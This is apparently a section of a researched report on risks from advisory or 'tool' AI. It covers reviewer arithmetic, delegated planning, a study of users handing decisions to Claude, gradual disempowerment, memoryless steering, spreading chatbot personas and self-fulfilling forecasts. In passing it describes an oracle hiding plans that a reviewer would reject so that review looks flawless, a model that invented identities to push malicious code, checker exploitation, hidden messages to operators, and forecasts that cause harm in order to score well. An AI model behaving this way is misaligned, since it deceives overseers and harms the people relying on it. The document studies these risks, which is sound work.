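Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that the story would work without an AI. A human inventor could spend years on the generator, succeed, and make the same mistake. Byrnes thought ordinary measures could reduce the problem, such as training courses for inventors and teams that look for misuse before publication. He also thought no AI could remove it completely, because AI systems will always have gaps in their knowledge too. Wentworth largely accepted that the AI was not essential, but he wanted a system's ability to detect subtle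 problems to grow along with its ability to design things.

Byrnes is right that the mistake is an old one, but AI changes who can make it. An inventor who has worked on a reactor for years has probably learned enough physics to see that it could be used to make a bomb, and has had time to think of it. Someone who types a request and gets a finished design an hour later has had no such chance to learn or think. Because the model in the story knew the answer, a partial remedy would have been for the developer to have it check every design for dangerous uses, so that users didn't have to think to ask. That would not help with dangers the model failed to recognise.

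### How much depends on the share of harmful plans

Simple arithmetic shows when human review is enough. Suppose there are 1,000 plans that would all achieve what the user asked for, but some are sound and the rest would do serious harm. A reviewer passes every sound plan and rejects 95% of the harmful ones. The 95% is an assumption, since it would take experiments to find out how often people catch bad advice.

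| Sound plans among the 1,000 | Harmful plans that pass review | Share of approved plans that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. With 500 sound plans, an approved plan is very probably safe. With ten, an approved plan is probably harmful, and if the plans arrive in random order, the reviewer will on average read 90 harmful ones before the first sound one. For only 5% of approved plans to be harmful in that case, the reviewer could miss no more than about one harmful plan in 1,900.

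This is why people who agree about how well humans review plans can still disagree about tool AI. In Arnold's dialogue, Wentworth complains that people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. If they are right, careful reading achieves most of what Karnofsky hoped it would, but if Wentworth's own picture is right, it achieves very little. Nobody has measured the share of plans that are reasonable for any difficult task, and it surely varies by task.

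Armstrong's argument makes the bottom of the range worse. The system could predict which plans the reviewer will reject and leave them out. If ten of the plans are sound, the reviewer now sees only about 60 and approves them all. Five in six of the approved plans are still harmful, but the review appears to be going perfectly.

### Where the argument begins to hold

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to the dialogue by suggesting a test, which was to replace "cure cancer" throughout Arnold's post with other tasks: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar one, taking over the United States, working out how to align AI with human intentions, and taking over the galaxy.

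The argument has the same structure for every task, but it plainly fails for chess. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching for winning moves, and none has tried to seize power. Ngo thought the argument very likely failed for the poem too, guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to grant that it worked for the galaxy. Whether it works must therefore depend on the task, and he wanted to know what made curing cancer one of the dangerous ones. People find cancer research hard and need a great deal of initiative to do it, but they are also badly suited to abstract thinking, which is how chess programs overtook them. A system might overtake them at cancer research in the same way, with much less initiative than a human researcher has.

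Several commenters answered that a powerful enough system would be dangerous even when the task is chess. One imagined a player asking an oracle for the plan most likely to win. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster concludes that the player knows about an affair and loses on purpose. The player has carried out the plan without understanding it. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do tasks better and would be dangerous, but he asked whether the first system able to do a given task has to be highly agentic. A program can play superb chess without blackmailing anyone, so training a system to play superb chess need not produce one that blackmails people.

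Ngo compared this with evolution. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped their intelligence for building societies and not for mathematics. Developers train AI systems differently, so a system could do important science while it was still poor at gaining power. Ngo expected this reasoning to fail eventually, once systems became general enough to take over even without a special talent for it. He hoped it would hold long enough for people to get useful work out of the earlier systems.

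In a long written conversation with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that calling a problem intellectual doesn't make its answer harmless, because "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world". He also doubted that an AI's abilities could be neatly separated. He argued that a system trained to drive red cars extremely well could also drive blue ones, and he believed that proving theorems has more in common with manipulating people than it appears to, because humans use the same reasoning for both. But he conceded that a shallow system might prove a very hard theorem by memorising a vast number of patterns and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, though his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

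One answer to Ngo was that danger depends on how entangled a task is with the world, as well as on how hard it is. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is very hard but isolated, whereas starting a company means dealing with customers, rivals and officials. Ngo accepted the distinction but asked why danger should begin at any particular level, since it might begin only with systems that can handle tasks ten times as difficult as the ones his critics had in mind.

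### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

One task on Ngo's list, proving the Riemann hypothesis, has since been done with AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove it, though the attempt improved a related result. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of steering the work towards the right ideas until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

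Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compiled, that the code proved that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Mathematicians could therefore rely on the result before anyone could explain all of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a successful check of all 175,187 files, but his own 265-page guide to the argument still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

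This supports Ngo's guess, because an AI system did most of the hardest part of a famous problem and produced a proof, not a scheme to gain resources. Computer checking also removes one of Yudkowsky's four difficulties in this field, since nobody has to understand an answer that a computer can check completely. An AI could still produce a version of the cheap cure by exploiting a bug in the checker instead of proving anything. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this worry spread in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such bugs. Breitner had seen no AI try this unless asked to, and programmers responded by building more checkers, including some they had proved correct.

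The proof is much weaker evidence about whether mathematical ability comes separately from dangerous abilities. Ngo had hoped for systems that were far better at science than at acting in the world. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and four months before the proof another Claude model, Mythos 5, had invented identities to press a stranger into accepting malicious code. That seems closer to Yudkowsky's analogy of red and blue cars. In Ngo's favour, the attack failed, and models still do worse at tasks where success is a matter of judgement than at tasks with checkable answers.

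Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company producing a large stock of partly enriched uranium. He was worried about what the same methods would produce next, whether or not the proof itself was dangerous.

The proof doesn't settle the main disagreement about tasks entangled with the world, and the arithmetic of the 1,000 plans shows why. Suppose a proof checker misses one bad proof in a million. Even if only ten of 1,000 candidate proofs are sound, about one approved proof in 10,000 will be bad. With a check that good, the share of bad candidates hardly matters, so a success in mathematics can't show what the share is elsewhere. No comparable check exists for a plan to cure cancer or build a company. A laboratory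 can test whether a drug kills tumour cells, but it can't run the whole plan in advance and observe every effect on patients, rivals and governments. Missing a bad plan is also more serious, because it can kill people rather than just leave an error in mathematics.

One commenter on Arnold's post argued that nobody can write a full plan for a messy problem in advance, because each surprising result changes what to do next. Even in chess, a list of replies to everything the opponent might do would be far too long. An oracle asked for such a plan could therefore find none, run out of time, or recommend building another AI to handle events, and that AI would then be the one to worry about. The commenter allowed that cancer might be an exception, if enough fast trial and error could cure it. Otherwise the oracle can only give one step at a time, with the user reporting what happened and carrying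 out the next step without necessarily knowing what it is for.

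## The view that the risk moves to people who hand over their planning

In delegated planning, a person lets the system decide what to do next and then does it. If the system is an oracle that can give only one step at a time, the person may never see the whole plan. On the third view, delegated planning can lead to harm even if the system has no aims and most of its advice is good, because people who stop planning also stop doing things that protected them, such as asking whether the next step still makes sense.

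Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised part of this worry in their 2012 work on oracles, noting that an oracle might behave perfectly while its operators made mistakes, used it to gain power, or skipped precautions to stay ahead of a rival project. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, adds that the economy or society could come to depend on an oracle so much that "we dare not turn it off".

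Suppose that for five years a hospital lets a chatbot plan its use of beds, and the staff who used to do this retire. Someone then discovers a fault that harms two patients a month, but turning the system off would harm ten a month. The managers would reasonably leave it on. The system has done nothing to protect itself, and resetting it every night wouldn't help, because the hospital would still depend on it.

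### What changes when someone else makes the plan

Suppose the manager of a nursing home wants shorter medicine rounds at night so that her staff have more time for residents. She asks a chatbot how to shorten the rounds and doesn't mention the residents. It suggests giving several drugs together in the evening, and the home does so. The home is now working towards the goal in the chatbot's answer, shorter rounds, and nobody has checked whether this gives staff more time for residents.

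She is also less likely to notice if the plan fails. If she had drawn up the old schedule herself, she might have known that two of the drugs were hours apart because together they make people unsteady, and she would have taken a fall at night as a warning. The chatbot has no information about a fall unless she reports it. If it is stateless and she later asks why it moved the drugs, it will have to make up an explanation from whatever she tells it, so the home could be following a plan that nobody can properly explain.

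It is often sensible to hand over a plan, as people do with doctors and accountants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that GPS has made it unnecessary to navigate by the stars, yet people are no less able to go where they want. They count a person as disempowered only if the person's beliefs become less accurate, or their judgements or actions stop matching their own values. They add that patients depend heavily on doctors, which is why medical training includes so much ethics. Unlike a doctor, a stateless chatbot can't follow up the next week.

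### How often people let Claude decide

To measure how often such dependence occurs, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user was handing over moral judgements, and whether the user was handing over decisions or actions that depended on their values. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

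Anthropic published the rates for each level of severity:

| What the conversation put at risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's own moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's own decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The last row is the closest available measure of how often people ask a chatbot to decide for them. Its three levels together cover about 3% of all conversations. Most were mild cases, in which someone asked a question like "should I send this now?" and kept the final say. In moderate cases, users regularly handed over some significant decisions, and in severe cases they handed over many decisions in different parts of their lives. Moderate and severe cases made up about 0.9% of conversations, which would be about 900,000 a day on a service with 100 million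 daily conversations, the volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating in at least one of the three categories, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. In one group of conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest and got complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one, sometimes more than 100 times in a conversation. Users had usually asked for the advice and rarely objected to it, which fits the third view better than the idea that a scheming system gradually overcomes people's resistance.

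The researchers also found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that people had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held those beliefs.

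The company would have missed much of this if it had relied on users' ratings. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

This could lead to worse advice if companies train models to please users. The researchers tested one link in that process with 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, to pick the best. This hardly changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement, so the preference model neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

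The study can't show how often delegated planning ends in serious harm. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they usually couldn't tell what the user did next. Someone who regretted following advice might never have returned to say so, so the rates of regret and false belief are probably underestimates. The automatic ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people were relying on Claude more or whether different people were leaving ratings.

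Most of the damage they describe, such as broken relationships and lost money, also falls below this report's threshold for serious harm. The study is good evidence that many people hand over decisions and that some regret it, but much weaker evidence about danger to life.

### When many people get the same advice

A bad plan from a friend affects one household, but a popular chatbot can give the same bad plan to thousands. If 10,000 nurses each answer a question about a dose from their own knowledge, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, on average ten will be wrong, and their colleagues will probably know better. If all 10,000 instead ask one system that has the same chance of being wrong but gives everyone the same answer, the average is still ten errors. Usually, though, there are none, and once in 1,000 such questions all 10,000 nurses are wrong. Colleagues who check with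 the same system will then confirm the mistake.

Real chatbots give less uniform answers than this, because they generate text partly at random and users phrase questions differently. One advantage of a shared mistake is that the developer can correct it for everyone at once, if somebody discovers it.

People who rely on an AI system can take a while to notice its mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool only raised alerts, and staff still had to treat the patient. A missing alert is particularly hard to notice because nothing happens to prompt a check. The missed cases would have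 done much more harm in hospitals that relied on the alerts than in those where staff kept looking for sepsis themselves.

Correct advice can also do harm. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which Karnofsky had used as his model of a safe tool. An app that finds the fastest route for each driver can slow them all down, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

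Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning. Each of two routes has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The routes have these roads in opposite order. With 2,000 drivers on each, everyone needs

2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

The town then builds a very short link in the middle, so that drivers can take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. At first that takes only 40 minutes, and the app recommends it. Once everyone has followed the advice, the journey takes

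4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

No driver can save time by ignoring the app, because using a wide road would now take 85 minutes. Everyone has received correct advice, yet they arrive 15 minutes later than before. The app needs no memory or power to act to cause this delay, and a driver who checked its advice carefully would find nothing wrong with it.

People who watch the whole system can catch some of these problems. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests checking a random sample of an oracle's answers after it has given them, so that it cannot predict which ones people will check. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below three in 1,000. One such test can protect every user, which is a benefit of many people relying on the same system. But at three in 1,000, ten million answers would still contain 30,000 errors, and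 checking answers one by one would not reveal a traffic jam caused by many people following similar answers.

### How reliance could become a loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small decisions to use AI, without any AI planning it. The argument has six steps, and the right-hand column below shows what each step would require of AI.

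| Step in the argument | What it requires of AI |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. | Nothing. |
| People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought. | Nothing. |
| If the systems need people less, people have less influence over them. | Advice can replace much of the thought, but replacing the work takes AI that acts. |
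| Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people do. | Advice is enough if people follow it. |
| Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their money to change laws. | Advice is enough. Tobacco companies did this without AI. |
| People can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable to meet their basic needs. | Probably AI that acts, across most of the economy. |

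None of the steps requires a model that remembers, because companies and governments keep their own records and can give them to a stateless system. The power to act matters much more, especially in the third step. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies have to produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere. States would also depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

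Much of this mechanism fails when AI only advises. People still have to do the work, so they still earn wages and pay taxes, and a soldier can still refuse to fire on a crowd. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. A system that needs a person for every action would be unlikely to take enough jobs to cause this.

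Advice could still weaken the part of human influence that comes from judgement. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Officials and police officers also have discretion, and their different consciences make it hard for a government to do monstrous things. If they all asked the same chatbot whether to obey an order, they could still refuse, but they would probably all refuse or all obey.

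Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition keeps the process going, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people who work with AI assistants outcompete those who work without them. If the assistants also shift those people's judgements, an increasing amount of important work could reflect values that nobody really holds.

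Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on each system to correct the others can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government might tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. The payments would protect their standard of living, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

The argument is plausible about the direction of the pressure but gives little indication of its strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption. That assumption matters because a slow process gives people time to interrupt it, for example after an accident or an election. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.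 Until people collect such figures, the last steps of the argument remain a warning about what could happen. The early steps already have some support, since people do hand over judgement voluntarily and often like the result.

### Whether competition removes the person

The protection that comes from needing a person for every action lasts only as long as companies keep the person. Gwern argues that they won't, because the person is usually the slowest part of the process. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to prepare an insurance decision and an employee takes another ten to approve it. Making the system infinitely fast would only double the output. The general rule is

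greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that the person takes)

Removing the employee also becomes more tempting as the system improves. If the system and the employee each take ten minutes, removing the employee doubles the output. If the system takes only one minute and the employee still takes ten, removing the employee multiplies the output by eleven.

The person may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose between the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People who rely on a system also lose the skills they would need to correct it, and they check it less as they come to trust it.

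Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to collect and which experiment to run next, while a tool has to work with the data it is given. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool may even recommend becoming an agent, because the best plan it can find may be to put the AI in charge.

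By 2026, the economic argument looks largely right for software, where many leading AI products already work as agents. The record of the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Today's agents are language models that learned much of what they know from a fixed collection of text, as a tool would, and developers turned them into agents afterwards. This makes the restriction less likely to last, because a company can turn an adviser into an agent quite cheaply.

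People remain important where success is harder to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that when leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers they produced. Gwern also expected laws and fear of rare disasters to slow the change, though he thought the pressure would never go away.

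A person can also stay in the process without contributing any judgement. Gwern saw signs of this among the people overseeing American military drones, who were under pressure to approve what the system proposed. Claude users who sent its messages unchanged were in a similar position. Claude was still only an adviser, because the users sent the messages themselves, but they did almost nothing else. On the third view, this matters as much as the spread of agents, because it can happen while every rule that requires a human decision is still in force.

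### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that society will hand over control as fast as AI improves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change, which they think will be slower. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

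If they are right, the later steps of gradual disempowerment will take a long time, and people will have many chances to respond. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are less reassuring about one such field, critical infrastructure in the United States. They write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to it, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. Even slow change is safe only if safeguards develop faster, so both accounts could be right about speed and still differ on the danger.

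Slow institutions also protect people only when they use AI through an institution. A hospital has to approve new software, train its staff and answer to regulators, but someone who wants a chatbot to run their private life can start immediately. In the Claude study, people handed over their judgement at the highest rate on relationships, and nobody reviews a message to a former partner before it is sent. The slowness of institutions is therefore a good argument against Kulveit and colleagues, but a weak one against the worry about individual users.

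Kapoor and colleagues' position also contains a tension, because they want to remove some obstacles to AI. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and want to find ways to speed up drug testing. But some of the procedures that slow AI down also require a person to understand a decision before approving it. Removing such a step to save time could bring gradual disempowerment closer, so it matters whether the step was catching mistakes or only causing delay.

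They mainly propose making society more resilient, so that it can cope when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. They call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. To become more resilient, organisations that delegate planning could keep a second system from another developer, record the reasons for a plan along with its steps, and regularly practise working without AI. The hospital that relied on a chatbot to plan its beds could plan them by hand for a week every year. If that cut the number of patients harmed by a month without the system from ten to one, the managers could justify switching it off to repair the fault that was harming two.

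## Can a system without memory still push events in one direction?

A stateless AI system could push events in one direction if something outside it stored the results and fed them back to it. A thermostat works this way. It keeps no record of yesterday's temperatures, but it holds a room at 20 degrees all winter by comparing the room's temperature with its setting and switching the heating on or off. It needs no memory because the room stores the effect of everything it has done so far. The view that forgetting removes most of the danger assumes that a stateless system can't follow anything through from one session to the next, and the thermostat is a reason to doubt that assumption.

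### When the user reports how far things have got

In delegated planning, the user can make up for the system's lack of memory by describing where things stand at the start of each session. The more of the situation the description covers, the more fully it replaces memory.

Mathematicians study decisions of this kind as Markov decision processes. At each moment the world is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on those two things:

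P(next state | current state, action)

Backgammon works like this. Someone who takes over a game halfway through needs to see the board and know whose turn it is, but not how the pieces got there. Two games that reach the same position have exactly the same possible futures, so the best move in one is also the best move in the other. In symbols, the value V of a state s is the most that a player can expect to gain from there onwards:

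V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of [immediate reward + average V(next state)]

The right-hand side doesn't include the history of the game, so the best action depends only on the current state, s. If there is a deadline, the state includes the time left. A system without memory that gets a complete description of the state can therefore choose the next step as well as a system that remembers everything.

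Suppose a man is restoring an old boiler. The job has ten steps, each of which works 90% of the time, and a failed step does no damage. If he gets a plan in one session and follows it blindly, all ten steps have to work the first time, and the chance of that is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If he instead opens a new session for each attempt, reports which steps are finished, and asks what to do next, he repeats only the steps that fail. Each step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so he finishes in about 11 sessions, and he has a 99.8% chance of finishing within 15. The system has no memory of earlier sessions. The same arithmetic would apply to a harmful project if failures are visible and the person survives them.

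Memory starts to matter when the description of a situation leaves something out, because two different states can then look the same to the decision-maker. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observed Markov decision process. Suppose a woman with a cough tells a stateless chatbot her symptoms, and it recommends the remedy that works most often, but the remedy fails. Each time she describes the same symptoms in a new session, its best answer is still that remedy, whereas a system with memory would move on to the next one.

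A user whose first remedy failed can tell the chatbot that she has already tried it, so that it suggests another. Even if she doesn't, a chatbot that picks at random between two remedies will take two sessions on average to name the other one, so randomness in its answers can partly replace memory. In general, though, the best decision depends on how likely each possible state is given everything that has happened so far, and somebody has to keep a record to work that out.

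The record also has to be accurate. If the man with the boiler notices only half of his failures, each step ends properly with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, and the whole job succeeds only 58% of the time. Adding memory to the chatbot product wouldn't help, because it would store the same mistaken reports. The system would need a way to inspect the boiler directly.

This limits a hidden aim much more than an open one. The man reports whatever he thinks matters for the boiler. If the system were also working towards something he didn't know about, he would have no reason to report progress on that, and might leave out the facts the system needed. Users therefore carry state well for their own goals, including malicious ones, but poorly for a goal the system hides from them.

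An oracle's answers can affect later sessions even after a reset has made it forget them. In the scheme that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described, the operators feed earlier answers back to the oracle, though they can read and edit them first. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, concludes that an oracle limited to yes-or-no answers might in principle send a hidden message, but that it is unclear whether this could work in practice.

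### The same lean in every session

A stateless system can also push in one direction when nobody reports anything, because every session starts from the same weights. Suppose a family asks a chatbot about 100 small purchases in separate sessions, and each answer moves them one step towards spending or saving. If both are equally likely, the steps mostly cancel out, and the family typically ends up about 10 steps (√100) from where it began. If the weights make the chatbot favour spending 60% of the time, the family ends up 20 steps towards spending on average.

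The difference between the effects of chance and the lean grows with the number of answers. Over 10,000 answers, chance alone would typically move people about 100 steps, while the lean would move them 2,000. This can happen without a plan in any session, and the lean could be an accident of training.

But a fixed lean is a crude way to steer. The system can't adapt to someone's resistance unless that person mentions it, and the lean may reverse when circumstances change. If the family says it is overdrawn, the same weights may well produce advice to save, so the drift would stop at some level of debt instead of continuing for ever.

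A lean in an AI system's answers can produce effects that add up, such as many people each taking slightly more financial risk. It is badly suited to a plan in which particular people must do particular things in the right order. For example, Anthropic calculated that identical copies that can't communicate often fail when exactly one of them has to act.

Developers also have a good chance of detecting a bias in a stateless system, because they can repeat the same question as often as they like from the same starting point. In 1,000 trials, an unbiased system would almost never favour spending in more than 55% of its answers, so a rate of 60% would stand out clearly. With product memory, each user's version of the chatbot may behave differently, and testers would have to guess at millions of personal histories. However, developers will find only the biases they think to test for.

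### Chatbot personas that people copy into new sessions

Some users have gone beyond reporting progress and tried to preserve a chatbot's character from one session to the next. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) draws on Adele Lopez's review of hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. From early April 2025, many users of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, announced that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbots had taken on personas (characters a model keeps up during a conversation) that claimed to be conscious and wrote at length about spirals and recursion.

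Users spread the personas with two kinds of text. Seeds, as Lopez calls them, are short prompts that get a model to adopt this sort of character. Lopez tried a few on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half the attempts worked. Spores are longer records that define one particular persona, so that its user can bring it back in a new session or move it to another company's model. Like the progress report on the boiler, a spore lets a new session continue from an earlier one. Users who weren't programmers passed around guides to making spores.

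In a discussion below *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reported having recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up by Lopez, adds that in about 30% of cases the persona and its user began a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Many manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models. If that worked, the pattern would be in those models' weights, and nobody would need to keep copying it.

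Memory, rather than copying, may explain part of this. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past chats, and users said that this had contributed. People whom Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* describes as having suffered breakdowns while using ChatGPT also pointed to this memory, as well as to a version of GPT-4o released later that month that flattered users excessively. Many of the chatbots therefore had memory. Lopez replies that the wave began before the memory update. A stronger reply is that personas also turned up on Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek, which had no access to ChatGPT's stored notes, so somebody must have carried the text across.

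The common themes are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was probably trained on nothing written after January 2025, yet similar mystical themes appeared in its conversations. Lopez also found that GPT-4o would start on these themes with very little prompting. Similar weights could therefore have produced similar personas for strangers, just as a shared bias would give them similar advice about money.

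It is also hard to tell who was directing whom. Some commenters thought that users believed they were helping fellow conscious beings, which would make their actions misguided charity. Another described the model as a mirror that amplifies the user's own ideas. Lopez thought that people were motivated in large part by an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged, but accepted that one could doubt whether the personas were really "trying" to do anything.

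*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's work, offers an explanation that doesn't require the persona to have aims. It argues that the pattern of text reproduces, much as a virus does, and that the persona is only a symptom. Similarly, chain letters that tell readers to make ten copies become common while others disappear, although no letter has a memory or a plan. A friendly persona that sincerely asks for peaceful cooperation could be part of a pattern that harms users, so it would be a mistake to judge the persona by its friendliness.

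The essay also predicted how the pattern would evolve. Text that depends on a long private relationship should become less harmful, because it persists only if the user keeps functioning, while text that spreads through public posts can do more damage and still spread. If the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The pattern already seems to adapt poorly. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, about half of the accounts that Lopez was following stopped posting about spirals, so for many users the pattern had depended on that model.

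The cases come from people who chose to post in public, and Lopez could rarely see the conversations that started them. They are good evidence that some people will carry information between a chatbot's conversations for months, unpaid and often with enthusiasm, but poor evidence that a system could use this help to carry out a complicated plan. The only clear direction in these cases is towards more copying, which also happened with paper chain letters.

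### Forecasts that make themselves true

A single answer can push events if many people act on it. A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They describe a forecasting model by its parameters θ. D(θ) is the pattern of outcomes that results when people make decisions using that model, and the loss measures how far its forecasts miss. A model θ* is performatively stable if

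θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on outcomes drawn from D(θ*)

At a stable point, the outcomes people see while using the model give them no reason to replace it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, compares stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a new restaurant. Suppose that it has a 70% chance of surviving its first year if a published forecast f is 50%, and that every ten points added to the forecast raise the real chance by one point, because lenders read it:

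real chance = 0.70 + 0.10 × (f − 0.50)

Suppose a forecast of 70% leads to a real chance of 72%. If the developer retrains the model on the results, it will forecast 72%, which leads to a real chance of 72.2%. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at about 72.2%, where they match the real chance. Even if each version of the model is stateless, the forecasts move steadily in one direction because retraining carries information from one version to the next. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes aren't too sensitive to the model, but otherwise it may never settle.

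With squared error as the loss, a forecast of 75% scores slightly better than the stable forecast, even though the real chance is then only 72.5%. The 75% forecast is a little less accurate, but it moves the outcome further from an even chance, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecast gains points both for being accurate and for making the world more predictable.

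With a restaurant, the effect is small and even helpful. A bank can have two stable points that are very far apart. Suppose its customers withdraw their money if a trusted system puts the chance of failure above 50%. If the forecast is low, the bank fails with probability 0.02, and if the forecast is high, it fails with probability 0.99. Forecasters often use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. If p is both the forecast and the real chance, the expected score is

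p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

| Forecast of failure | Real chance of failure | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | −0.098 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.056 |

Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the second scores better because 99% is closer to certainty than 2% is. A system that developers select for accuracy therefore does better by predicting that the bank will fail. Across 1,000 such banks, the alarming forecasts would lead to about 990 failures instead of 20.

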